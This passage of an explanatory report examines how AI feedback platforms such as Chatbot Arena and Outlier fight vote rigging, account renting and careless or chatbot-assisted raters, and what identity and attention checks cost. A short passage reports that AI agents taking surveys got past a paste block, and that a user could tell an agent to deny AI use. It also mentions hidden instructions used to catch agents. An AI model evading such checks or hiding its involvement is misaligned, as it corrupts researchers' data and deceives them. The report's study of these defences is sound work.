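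Refusing or discounting prompts that someone has used before would, in theory, be far more effective. The researchers estimate that it would raise the attacker's costs by up to about $2.20 per action, or $453,000 over 206,000 interactions, at the model prices of the time, because the attacker would have to prepare for each prompt afresh. The estimate doesn't hold if the attacker can recognise the target model's answers whatever the prompt. Many people also ask chatbots the same things, so a site that discounts repeated questions gives less weight in its ranking to some of the most ordinary uses of the technology.

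A login seems to burden honest users less, because they usually already have an email address or phone number. The researchers expect that it could still change how people use the site once they no longer feel anonymous, and some may not vote at all.

These measures can raise the price of an account only so far, because an attacker can pay real people to vote through their own accounts. The researchers concede that stopping a well-funded attacker who does this would be almost infeasible. If 4,120 people each accepted $10 for 50 interactions, the attack would cost $41,200, no matter how carefully the site had checked their passports.

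### Which checks Arena applies

When the paper appeared, Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and it was adding logins and another bot check. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an outdated policy page, listed Sybil attacks as a concern and described the planned logins as optional.

Arena still appears to accept votes for its text ranking without a login. *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), updated in November, describes the voting process without mentioning one. Arena (2026) does not include text battles among the features that need a login, which include the image and video arenas and direct chats with a model of the user's choice. Creating an account takes a Google login or a confirmed email address that isn't temporary. Arena does not mention requiring a phone number or an identity document. Some text votes do come from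 account holders, because since May 2026 Arena has counted votes from some direct chats that it turns into anonymous contests partway through.

Arena's written rules are stricter than its checks. Its *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) allows one account per person and bans account sharing, automated access, bad-faith votes and payment for votes. These terms give the company grounds to remove a cheat it has found, but they don't help it find one, since an email address does not reveal whether its owner has another. Arena's *Privacy Policy* (2025) says that the site may log internet addresses and device details, and may use personal information to detect fraud. These records could link accounts run from one computer, but they could also make students in a shared computer room look like a single voter.

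Arena also limits how often people can use each model and how often they can chat overall. When it described these caps in March 2026, it said that anyone who reached one had to wait. By June, it had added a daily usage limit for everyone, which resets after 24 hours. But in an experiment that Arena described in August, text and code battles did not count towards the daily limit. This exemption makes sense because Arena depends on votes, but it means that the daily limit does not restrict battles, the activity an attacker would need most. The older rate limits may still do so.

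In the formula's terms, Arena keeps the account price low, and at least some of its limits reset. It probably protects against directed voting mainly by blocking bots and removing suspicious votes afterwards.

Requiring everyone to log in would not have fully solved the problem. On 3D Arena, another voting site for AI models, the organisers added voter authentication to prevent cheating and bots. According to dylanebert's *Preventing cheating*, they then saw some users trying to skew votes against certain models and excluded them from the count.

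### Accounts whose owner is not the worker

Paid platforms check much more at sign-up, so their main weakness is what happens to an account afterwards. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigates a trade in accounts on Outlier, the Scale AI company that hires people to train and rate AI systems. New workers give their name, address and tax details, confirm a phone number and supply an identity document. Outlier's pay depends on the country where an account is registered, so an account in Spain or Canada can earn far more than one in Kenya or India. On Facebook and WhatsApp, people sell the higher-paying accounts to workers elsewhere, or the registered owner lets someone else do the work and takes a share of the pay.

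Two reporters posed as participants in the market for accounts. One persona, with a Spanish phone number, heard from someone with a Kenyan number who wanted to open an account in the persona's name. The reporters went along until Outlier asked for photo identification, so they did not find out whether the application would have succeeded. The contact claimed to get ten false accounts ready for work each day. Another persona advertised an account and offered 40 per cent of its earnings. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer, and one of them said that an owner in Canada paid 50 per cent. Another sent images of work on an Italian account.

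The asking prices were low. One seller wanted $70 for an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour, so a buyer could have recovered the price in two hours. Another person offered access to an Indian account for $25. Even at $25, the 4,120 accounts in the leaderboard example would cost $103,000, which suggests document checks would make an attack on that scale much more expensive. But Outlier accounts earn wages, unlike Arena accounts, so Arena users might lend theirs for less.

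AlgorithmWatch provides good evidence that the trade exists, but not of its size, because most of the evidence comes from people with a reason to exaggerate. The $70 seller took $100, demanded another $50 and never handed anything over. Outlier replied that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting work, that it also uses behavioural signals and fraud detection, and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. It did not directly answer when the reporters asked whether it could be certain that the registered people did the work. Some evidence supports its claim to act on fraud. A man who managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and an American student who worked for the company from Germany said that bans had increased.

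Someone who rents an account may still give good ratings. One of the Kenyan workers said that poor work gets accounts suspended, which gives a renter a reason to be careful, and a good mathematician in Nairobi may judge a proof better than the account's owner in Toronto would. The harm depends on the purpose of the project. A project collecting Spanish users' views on tone or politeness would record a Kenyan worker's view as a Spanish one. If one worker used five rented accounts, the project would count that person as five raters, because each account would be backed by a different genuine passport, and any degree listed on an account would belong to someone else.

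Pay gaps between countries drive much of the trade in rater accounts, so equal pay would probably reduce that trade more than another document check would. Some of it would continue, because people also borrow accounts to join projects closed to their country or to return after a ban.

Account sharing seems to be common in gig work generally. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, surveyed US gig workers in fields such as driving, delivery, caregiving and online freelancing. According to Biometric Update's *ID renting big problem for gig economy*, one in four had rented or sold access to an account, as had nearly one in three younger workers. Help Net Security's *Who's on the other end?* adds that nearly half had rented or sold access themselves or knew of others who had.

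TransUnion sells identity checks, so it benefits when the problem looks large. Neither report gives the sample size. The figure also counts anyone who has ever rented out an account, so the share of jobs done by the wrong person could be much smaller, as with chatbot use among survey workers. But workers may be reluctant to admit breaking the rules, which would make the figure too low. The true figure for AI rating could be higher than for deliveries, because a rater, unlike a courier, can work through an account on another continent. It could also be lower, because paid rating platforms may be stricter than delivery apps.

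### Whether repeated face checks help

A platform can periodically ask for a new face video and compare it with the one from sign-up. After press reports that couriers in Britain were renting accounts, the delivery companies Deliveroo, Just Eat and Uber Eats increased their face checks, according to Biometric Update. No figures show how much renting fell as a result. One Facebook page had already offered to connect people with someone who could get them past the selfie check.

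The benefit of repeated identity checks should depend on how easily the worker can reach the account's owner. Suppose a platform asks for a face video in one work session out of ten, at random. If the owner has sold the account and disappeared, the buyer has an 88 per cent chance of failing a check within 20 sessions. If the owner is available for a check half the time, that falls to 64 per cent. If the owner is always available, as a brother in the same home might be, it falls to zero. Repeated checks should therefore work best against accounts sold to strangers abroad and worst against accounts shared within a household.

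The checks also flag honest workers. At NIST's limit of 1 false non-match in 100, about 2 per cent of honest workers would fail at least once in the same 20 sessions. If 250 accounts in a pool of 1,000 had absent owners, the checks would flag about 220 of those accounts and 15 honest workers. If only 10 had absent owners, the checks would flag 9 of those and 20 honest workers, so most of the people locked out would be honest. A platform can't tell which of these cases it is in unless it knows how common account renting is among its raters.

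Even an identity check that works perfectly confirms who is at the computer only while the camera is on. After passing it, the account owner can let someone else do the work, or click through the next forty comparisons without reading them.

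## Does proof of engagement show that a rater read the output?

Platforms look for careless raters with attention checks, gold questions, minimum times, records of typing and pasting, screen recordings and written reasons. All of these give only indirect evidence of reading, such as a correct reply or two minutes on the page. Raters can often produce that evidence without reading the output, and an honest rater who reads everything can still fail a check.

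### How raters read AI answers

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, the most direct study of raters' reading, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of AI answers so that raters could see only the words under the mouse. They recruited 300 people through Prolific and had three of them judge each of 1,000 pairs of answers. On average, the mouse rested on 55 per cent of the words in the answers for long enough to suggest reading. Some skipping is normal, because readers pass over words such as "a" and "the", but the skipped words clustered near the ends of answers, and raters skipped more of the answer they rejected (about 22 words, against 16 in the one they chose).

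Partial reading was not obviously careless. Raters who agreed with each other covered 58 per cent of the words, and those who disagreed covered 57 per cent. Those who disagreed also read slightly more slowly, perhaps because they found the choice harder. A rater who stops reading a rambling answer halfway may already know enough to reject it, but would miss a dangerous dose recommended in the last sentence. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the later parts of answers.

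The blurred page is fairly strong proof of engagement, since a person cannot read the text without moving the mouse. But it makes reading slower and less natural, and most platforms use a simpler method.

### Attention checks and minimum times

An attention check gives an instruction, such as to select "strongly agree", and records whether the person follows it. Someone who follows the instruction has probably read it, but the check doesn't show whether they also read two long answers on the next page.

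Honest people can fail these checks. Silber's survey study, *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, found that 61 per cent of those who failed a check seemed to have done so deliberately. More people passed when they received an understandable reason for the check. Curran and Hauser (2019) had people think aloud while answering questions that supposedly have only one sensible answer, such as whether leprechauns pay them every two weeks. Participants occasionally gave valid reasons for the "wrong" answer.

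Trap questions may also make people deliberate more, according to *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data*, though other research found no effect on answers to rating scales. *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* treats excluding everyone who fails as valid only under certain statistical assumptions. For example, if people who fail because they resent trap questions also dislike bossy chatbots, removing them would make bossy answers look more popular than they are.

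Attention checks are also a weak defence against automation. Prolific compared them with other methods when it validated its agent detector on some of its best-rated participants. According to the company's own figures, reported in *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026), humans passed the classic attention checks 86 per cent of the time and agents 68 per cent. Mouse tracking caught 94 per cent of agents and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of humans. Three visual illusions caught every agent, but 29 per cent of humans also failed them. Even a perfect version of these tests would establish only that a human was present, not that they had read the output, since a bored person also moves the mouse.

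A minimum time is even easier to satisfy. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) required raters of chatbot answers to send at least three queries and spend at least 90 seconds. This stops raters from clicking through in ten seconds, but they can still open another tab and come back later. A single minimum also works poorly when items vary in length. The comparisons that de Langis and colleagues used ran from 52 to 825 words. At the pace of their raters who agreed with each other, reading every word would take about 16 seconds for the shortest comparison and more than four minutes for the longest. A 90-second minimum would therefore delay honest raters on short items and do little to stop careless raters from skimming long ones.

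### Ten gold questions

Gold questions test the judgement itself. Suppose a platform mixes ten of them into a rater's work and requires eight correct answers. If the rater matches the key with probability p on each one, independently, then:

P(pass) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The terms are the chances of getting exactly eight, nine and ten right. The table gives the results for five invented raters at pass marks of eight and seven.

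| Rater | Matches the key | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 7 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with the same views as the key | 90% | 93% | 99% |
| Careful, with different views on some items | 75% | 53% | 78% |
| Reads half the items and guesses the rest | 70% | 38% | 65% |
| Flips a coin every time | 50% | 5.5% | 17% |
| Copies a chatbot that nearly always matches the key | 95% | 99% | over 99% |

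The test is good at stopping raters who answer at random, but poor at distinguishing a careful rater with unusual views, who fails almost half the time, from one who reads only every other item. Lowering the pass mark to seven lets through more careful raters with unusual views, but triples the number of random answerers who pass.

Adding questions doesn't solve this. With 100 gold questions and a pass mark of 80, the careful rater who matches the key on 75 per cent of items would pass only 15 per cent of the time. A longer test measures agreement with the key more precisely, and this rater disagrees with it more often than the pass mark allows. With frequent testing, even raters whose views match the key are likely to fail eventually. Someone with a 93 per cent chance of passing each week has only a 48 per cent chance of passing ten weeks in a row.

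### Why preferences make poor gold questions

If a gold question is about which answer gives the correct boiling point of ethanol, a rater who disagrees with the key is wrong. But if it is about which answer is kinder or more useful, the key can come only from other people's preferences or from a model that predicts them. Suppose 60 per cent of people would prefer the first of two answers. A careful rater and an expert, each with a 60 per cent chance of choosing it, will agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a rater choosing at random would agree with the expert 50 per cent of the time.

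Gold questions made from real comparisons can be nearly as bad. The raters in the blurred-text study made the same choice as the dataset's original annotator 59 per cent of the time. If a platform used ten of those pairs as gold questions and treated the original choices as correct, a rater with that match rate would have a 15 per cent chance of getting at least eight right.

Liu and colleagues calculated in *How Humans Help LLMs* how many of a rater's labels an expert would have to inspect to distinguish committed raters from less committed ones with reasonable accuracy. In three of the four preference datasets they studied, the expert would need roughly 100 to 500 labels. That figure is optimistic because the calculation assumes the expert knows how popular each answer is. Far fewer labels were enough in the fourth dataset, where most preferences were clear. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs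 a week, auditing several hundred of them would cost so much that the company could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

Their alternative is to show each rater some pairs twice. If a rater pays full attention to a share η of the items and guesses on the rest, they repeat a choice with probability 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ allows for honest changes of mind. With δ at 0.1, a fully attentive rater repeats 95 per cent of their choices and one who guesses on a fifth of the items repeats 86 per cent. Raters with unusual taste can still pass this test. But someone who always picks the longer answer would repeat every choice without reading the answers, and a chatbot's choices may be highly consistent too.

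Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), mostly the same team, kept gold questions but tried to choose them better. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* argues that a good gold question must have an answer nearly everyone would give and must look like the rest of the work. The team used a reward model to pick candidates, taking the pairs where its preference was most certain. In most of the six datasets they examined, among the tenth of pairs where the model was most certain, its choice matched the recorded preference more than 90 per cent of the time.

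They then had 90 Prolific workers choose the safer response in nine pairs each, of which two were gold. For half the workers, the gold questions were ordinary-looking pairs. For the others, the same pairs carried an explicit instruction to select a particular response. Accuracy on the remaining seven pairs was as follows:

| Type of gold question | Workers who got both right | Workers who missed at least one |
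|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Pair with an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated the two groups by 11 points and the instructed ones by 7. With 45 workers in each half and two gold questions per worker, that four-point difference could easily be chance. It is more telling that the workers who failed were right on more than 80 per cent of the other pairs. Guessing would average 50 per cent, so most of them had evidently been reading.

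A diligent rater can also fail an instructed question. In one case, the task was to choose the safer response, but workers were instructed to select a response that explained how to torment a former partner on social media. Anyone who concentrated on the responses and overlooked that instruction would have chosen the safer one, as the task required, and lost the bonus.

### Paying raters by their gold answers

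The workers in that experiment earned £1, plus 50p if they answered both gold questions correctly. With ten gold questions and a pass mark of eight, the same bonus would be worth an average of 46p to a careful rater who shares the key's views, 26p to a careful rater who matches it on 75 per cent of items, and 3p to a rater who flips a coin. Paying 5p per correct answer instead would give them about 45p, 38p and 25p respectively. This penalises honest disagreement less, but it also rewards guessing.

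Raters may respond strategically to either scheme. Under a pass mark, a rater who is comfortably above it can make less effort with little risk to the bonus, so effort tends to settle just above the mark. Liu and colleagues compare schemes by their shortfall, meaning how much worse off the company is than if it could observe effort directly. With n gold questions, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a pass mark and 1/n under proportional pay. Going from 25 questions to 100 would divide it by about 2.4 under a pass mark and by 4 under proportional pay. These results assume that raters dislike risk and weigh effort against pay. Liu, Cai and colleagues also see an advantage in the pass mark, because it gives the company clearer control over raters' effort.

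### Records of pasting and typing

A web page can record what people copy, paste and type. Xu and Malkin tested the value of these records in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, running five versions of a survey in July and August 2025. The 250 participants answered multiple-choice and open questions about drones and privacy. They were a comparable group, but did not rate AI outputs. All lived in the United States and had approval rates above 98 per cent.

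| Version | Platform | Participants | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Ten minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five minutes | MTurk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Five minutes, copying and pasting disabled | MTurk | 51 | at least 27.5% |

Chance could explain the differences among the Prolific figures, which represent four, one and zero people, but not the gap between the platforms.

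Except in the version of the survey that disabled pasting, Xu and Malkin suspected participants of using AI if they admitted it, if they both copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten from elsewhere, or if they pasted something for every open question. A single copy or paste was weak evidence, since 31 per cent of people did one or the other. The pasted text could be more revealing. One participant pasted an answer that included "Ask ChatGPT", a label from the chatbot's interface, and deleted those words before submitting.

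Other records were less useful. Suspected users clicked the mouse about as often as everyone else. Switching tabs was more common among them, but as a test it missed many suspects and flagged many other people. Suspected users took a median of ten minutes, against six for everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result doesn't support the common practice of treating unusually fast work as a sign of AI use. Of the 44 researchers in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* who had noticed AI use in crowdsourced text, 28 had used speed this way.

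Xu and Malkin had no ground truth and developed their rules by inspecting the same responses to which they applied them. The 83.7 per cent is therefore a rate of suspected cases, and its error is unknown. The rules would flag an honest person who drafts every answer in a word processor and miss a chatbot user who retypes the output. Some of those who admitted AI use on MTurk may have been clicking at random.

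Only 67 per cent of suspected chatbot users correctly answered a multiple-choice question about a paragraph they had just seen, compared with 91 per cent of the others, even though the leading chatbots all answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin think some people used a chatbot for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest. If raters do the same, they could submit a polished explanation with a choice that neither they nor a chatbot had considered.

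Disabling copy and paste on MTurk lowered the quality of the data. About 29 per cent of participants gave answers that were irrelevant or no more than "yes" or "no"; one replied "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. In addition, 14 per cent of responses had no keystroke data, probably because those participants had tampered with the page's code. The block also removed the main evidence of AI use, so Xu and Malkin had to judge the responses individually, and the much lower rate of suspected AI use in this version may be misleading. They recommend leaving pasting enabled and recording it. They didn't try the block on Prolific, where they suspect it would work better.

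Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, blocked pasting in a Prolific study and found that 4.7 per cent of participants tried to paste anyway. They also hid an instruction in white text, which 1.6 per cent followed. Several people who passed every check still submitted identical nonsensical answers.

AI agents also leave traces. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three commercial agents attempt the survey 270 times. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers. Claude entered text without producing keyboard events, which got it past the paste block, but the missing events are easy to detect. Gemini refused every time. Agents disclosed AI use in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed, though a user could tell an agent to deny it.

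Preference comparisons leave much less to record. A rater who copies a question and two answers into a chatbot only has to click on a choice afterward, so the paste rules would miss it. A platform could flag long copies even when nothing is pasted back, but an honest rater might copy a passage to check a fact. A rater who photographed the screen with a phone would leave no trace.

### Raters who consult a chatbot

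A correctness test won't catch this rater either. It scores answers to a preference question against whatever most people or a reward model would choose, which a chatbot can often predict. The better the chatbot predicts this, the more reliably a rater who copies it passes. Comparing raters with one another may even favour the copier. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that GPT-4's choices between AI answers were initially more closely related to human choices than two experts' choices were to each other.

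Detectors of AI-written text can't tell whether a rater's click came from a chatbot, so Zhang, Pang and colleagues built a test for labels. The platform first has a chatbot judge the comparisons, then picks two on which the chatbot made the same choice. A rater gains a point for agreeing with another rater on the first comparison, and loses a point if their choice on the first matches the other rater's choice on the second. A rater who copies the chatbot will gain and lose equally on average, while one who reads the outputs should gain more than they lose, because attentive raters tend to disagree with the chatbot on the same comparisons.

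The method was tested on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, with some of the human raters replaced by simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. It scored a genuine rater above a cheat in about 85 per cent of pairings, against 70 per cent for the best of the older methods. But the simulated platform used the same chatbot as the cheats, whereas a real platform would have to guess which one they were using. Some genuine raters scored below the average cheat, and a careful rater who agrees with the chatbot would get little credit for reading the answers. The method also gives weaker protection against people who form their own view first and then blend it with the chatbot's.

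### Written reasons and screen recordings

Asking raters to explain their choices gives the platform text to run through detectors, but it can't safely infer from an explanation that the rater had reasons. Wu's participants fluently defended choices they had never made, and a chatbot can write a better defence than most people. Honest raters who write tersely or in a second language may look worse by comparison.

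Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested detectors on genuine answers to three surveys from before 2020 and on AI versions of those answers. When a model wrote the whole answer from the question alone, the best detector for each survey ranked the AI text as more suspicious than the human text in 81 to 93 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure was 64 to 74 per cent when a model only polished a person's own answer, and averaged 61 per cent for agents that imitated a particular respondent throughout the survey.

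Wang and colleagues did better by looking for patterns across a rater's answers, such as unusually even lengths. Their method caught 28 per cent of the agents at a setting that wrongly flags 5 per cent of humans. In a pool of 1,000 raters that included 50 such agents, it would flag 14 agents and about 48 humans. It also needs several written answers from each rater.

Prolific's detector for AI-written answers uses behaviour such as pasting and tab-switching. The company reports that 98.7 per cent of the answers the detector flagged in testing involved AI, and that it wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of the answers written without AI. But if only 1 per cent of answers involved AI, as in Sehgal and colleagues' count of survey submissions, then at the same false-positive rate, at most 63 per cent of flagged answers would involve AI.

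Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort, though they did not test it. A recording would show a rater using a chatbot in another tab, and it could supply the ground truth that their own study lacked. But it could also cast suspicion on a rater who opens a dictionary, and it would exclude honest people who refuse to let a company record their screen. It would miss a chatbot used on a phone. And if both answers stay on the screen for three minutes while the rater looks away, the recording will look much the same as if the rater had read them.

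## How much feedback is lost when raters must prove themselves, and whose?

Any check that stops dishonest raters also reduces honest feedback, because some honest raters fail it by accident, lack the right document or decide that voting isn't worth the trouble. An AI feedback platform could measure the loss by asking a random half of its visitors to log in and comparing how many votes each half cast. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* contains no such measurement for Chatbot Arena, and neither does the published account of 3D Arena, a voting site that requires a login.

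*3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) describes a site where visitors compare two computer-generated 3D objects. They need a free account with Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. By the end of May 2025, 8,096 people had cast 123,243 votes. A site can evidently require a free login and still be busy, but these figures cover only people who logged in, so we can't tell how many visitors left at the login page.

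They also don't show how much fraud remained. Ebert flagged 31 accounts whose votes departed so sharply from the consensus that there was less than a 1 in 100,000 probability of it happening by chance. If honest voters side with the consensus 70 per cent of the time, even a person who always opposes it must vote ten times before the test can flag them. Half of the site's voters cast eight votes or fewer.

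A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead too, because voters' standards change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of votes rating both answers as bad averaged 17.1 per cent and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose among returning voters, whom the researchers tracked by network address, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. If a site introduced a login in January, this share could therefore rise by about ten points by July for the same models, even if the login had no effect. Choices between the two answers were steadier, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend.

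### Wikis that began to require accounts

Wikis provide a much better measurement of what an account requirement costs, though their editors are only a comparable group. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis on Wikia, a hosting site now called Fandom. Each wiki had let anyone edit and then suddenly began to require an account. The researchers compared the weeks just before and just after the change, allowed each wiki its own size and trend, and looked for a jump at the moment of the switch. They treated an edit as bad if another user later undid it completely. Their estimates for a typical wiki were as follows:

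| Per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that someone later undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Other edits | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Lasting text (words added × later versions they survived in) | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% |
| Accounts editing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

The requirement kept out most vandalism, but the typical wiki lost about six good edits for every bad one it prevented. The loss of good edits could plausibly be from 21 to 45 per cent. The effect varied widely across wikis, with good edits falling on 86 and rising on 50.

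Some of the loss may be harmless. Undoing vandalism counts as an edit, so a wiki with 34 fewer bad edits needs up to 34 fewer repairs, which could explain about a sixth of the fall. But people who already had accounts also made about 37 per cent fewer good edits. Hill and Shaw think this is because they had been responding to unregistered visitors' contributions. The wikis had chosen to require accounts, perhaps during an unusual burst of vandalism. If the burst would have faded anyway, the estimates overstate the benefit.

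Public voting on AI outputs resembles wiki editing in that people do it briefly, without pay and with little reason to persist. But voters on a site like Arena don't respond to each other's votes, so losing newcomers shouldn't discourage the regulars in the same way. Free use of AI models also gives visitors a reason to log in. Paid raters already need accounts to receive their wages, so they would probably drop out much less often.

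If a voting site saw the same changes as the typical wiki, with votes in place of edits, requiring accounts would make its results harder to rig but would be a poor remedy for careless voting. If the bad votes were random clicks, which shrink the margin between outputs, the site's 661 weekly votes before the change would be worth about 576 honest ones. Its 419 votes afterwards would be worth about 399, so its data would be cleaner but contain 31 per cent less information. If all the bad votes instead backed the same output, they could reverse any contest in which the honest voters' favourite had less than 53.6 per cent of the honest votes before the change. Afterwards, they could reverse only contests in which it had less than 51.2 per cent.

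Even an optional request to register can reduce contributions. *Research:Value of IP Editing*, a Wikimedia research page, describes an experiment that asked wiki editors to create an account before they edited but let them decline. New registrations tripled, but overall productivity fell by 25 per cent because fewer people finished their edits. When the request made it clearer that editors could continue without registering, productivity still fell by 15 per cent.

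### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea tried a much stricter check on a different activity, posting comments. From July 2007, its largest websites had to verify people's identities before letting them post, and in 2009 the government extended the rule to sites with 100,000 daily users. Sites mostly checked a person's name and resident registration number through a credit agency, but could still display a nickname.

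Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* used posts from a political forum on a large portal, which displayed nicknames, and another on a newspaper site, which displayed real names. The portal forum averaged 462 posts a day in the three weeks before the law took effect and 388 in the three weeks after. Posts had risen slightly over the same weeks of 2006. The number of people posting each day hardly changed (122 before, 117 after), so the fall came mainly from people posting less. On the newspaper's forum, posts increased from 139 to 165 a day.

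The longer-term effect is unclear. Posts on the portal forum rose over the following six months, but activity there depended heavily on political events, and those months included a presidential election. In *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy on Internet*, Lyou (2013) counted comments on Daum, a leading portal, and found that they clearly fell at first and then seemed to keep declining.

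This evidence is little help in estimating how many people would abandon an identity check halfway through. Most large Korean sites had already verified their members at sign-up, so existing members had nothing new to do. They probably became more aware that the authorities could trace them, and online libel could lead to three years in prison. Someone comparing chatbots' pasta recipes has no such worry, although someone rating political answers might.

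### Hotel reviews with and without a booking

Some review sites require proof of purchase. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared reviews of the same 2,931 American hotels on two sites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months. The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor and 42 on Expedia. TripAdvisor's reviewers were also more critical, giving an average of 3.52 stars, compared with 3.95 on Expedia.

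Expedia's booking rule excluded guests who had booked by phone or on another site, however well they knew the hotel. The rule may not account for all of the two-thirds gap in reviews between the sites, because they also had different purposes and audiences.

Fake reviews probably explain only a small part of the 78-review gap. Mayzlin and colleagues estimated fakes indirectly, by comparing how reviews differed between the two sites for hotels with stronger and weaker reasons to cheat. By their estimate, an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next door to such an independent had six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. These figures are differences between types of hotel, not total numbers of fakes, but they are small compared with the gap.

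A chatbot's thumbs-up button already works somewhat like a rule that only customers who booked can leave a review, since the person who rates an answer is usually the one who asked for it. The platform can easily enforce such a rule because it holds the record of the conversation. The rule suits ratings of whether an answer was useful to the person who asked. For medical or legal answers, it would exclude outside experts, who may be best placed to notice a serious error.

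A user's description of a fault may also be harder to replace than one click among a million. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to a chatbot's answer, and asked two models to improve the answers. The larger model fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases when it saw the user's feedback and 70 per cent when it did not. For the smaller model, the figures were 53 and 26 per cent. Another AI model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and on these real conversations it agreed only weakly with human checkers (a kappa of 0.24). Agreement was much better (0.81) in a test on deliberately damaged answers, where feedback raised the repair rate from 86 to 96 per cent for the larger model and from 43 to 78 per cent for the smaller one.

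### Who drops out

Real checks don't remove raters at random. If one did, and a platform lost a third of its votes, its margins of error would widen by a little over a fifth. A large platform could accept that, but a ranking for a less common language might become too imprecise to use.

Document checks exclude people who have no accepted document. When the Constitutional Court of Korea struck down the real-name rule in August 2012, it noted that foreigners and overseas Koreans without a resident registration number could not post. An AI platform that accepts documents from only some countries would also exclude people. Some platforms may exclude whole countries on purpose, as the Scale AI memos proposed. Other people have a valid passport but don't want to give a rating company a video of their face.

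A check that takes a fixed amount of time is proportionally the biggest burden for people who planned to contribute little. Suppose an identity check takes five minutes and a vote takes 30 seconds. The check would more than double the time spent by the median 3D Arena voter, who casts eight votes, but add only a fifth for someone who casts 50. In South Korea, the law also seems to have discouraged occasional participants most. Of the people who posted on the portal forum in the month before it took effect, 31 per cent posted again the next month, compared with 37 per cent a year earlier. Cho and Kim found that people who had posted only once became less likely to return, while the heaviest posters became more likely to.

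Vote totals can understate the loss of raters. On 3D Arena, the 62 per cent of voters who cast ten votes or fewer supplied at most 40 per cent of the votes. If they all left, the site would lose most of its voters but keep at least 60 per cent of its votes.

People who get around a rule may be unusual too. According to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012), Google refused to apply the country's real-name system to YouTube in 2009 and instead turned off comments and uploads for users there. People could restore both by changing their country setting. A rating platform with restrictions this easy to evade would select for people who know how to do so.

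Platforms can change who participates without asking anyone to prove anything. *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors* examines the Korean portal Naver's decision to make users' past comments visible. Naver wanted to discourage malicious comments, but the number of comments of all kinds fell, and it fell more among older women than among other users.

Screening for attention can have a similar effect. *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?* (Berinsky, Margolis and Sances, 2014) found that passing attention checks in surveys was related to politically relevant characteristics such as age and race, so removing everyone who fails may leave a sample that is more attentive but less like the public. The paper recommends using several checks and reporting how results differ between more and less attentive respondents. Gold questions carry the same risk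 for raters of AI outputs, especially if honest people with minority views fail them more often.

How much the loss of raters matters depends on whether those who leave would have judged differently from those who stay. In a hypothetical pool split equally between two groups, 60 per cent of the first group and 38 per cent of the second prefer output A, so A loses with 49 per cent overall. If an authentication check then admits 90 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second, A wins with 50.4 per cent, although nobody has cheated or changed their mind. If both groups had liked A equally, the check would not have changed A's share.

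### Whether raters' backgrounds change their judgements

Several datasets let researchers test whether groups of raters judge AI outputs differently. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains an unusually large number of safety ratings for each of 1,340 conversations between people and a chatbot. Most labelling projects collect a few ratings per item and keep the majority verdict, which hides any pattern in who disagreed.

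Homan and colleagues analysed these ratings in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) and found that the 252 raters' judgements of safety varied with combinations of demographic characteristics, with especially strong effects for South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous and South Asian raters were particularly sensitive to how harmful a conversation was. Dividing 252 people by ethnicity, gender and age leaves some groups very small, so estimates for individual groups are less certain than the general finding that background matters.

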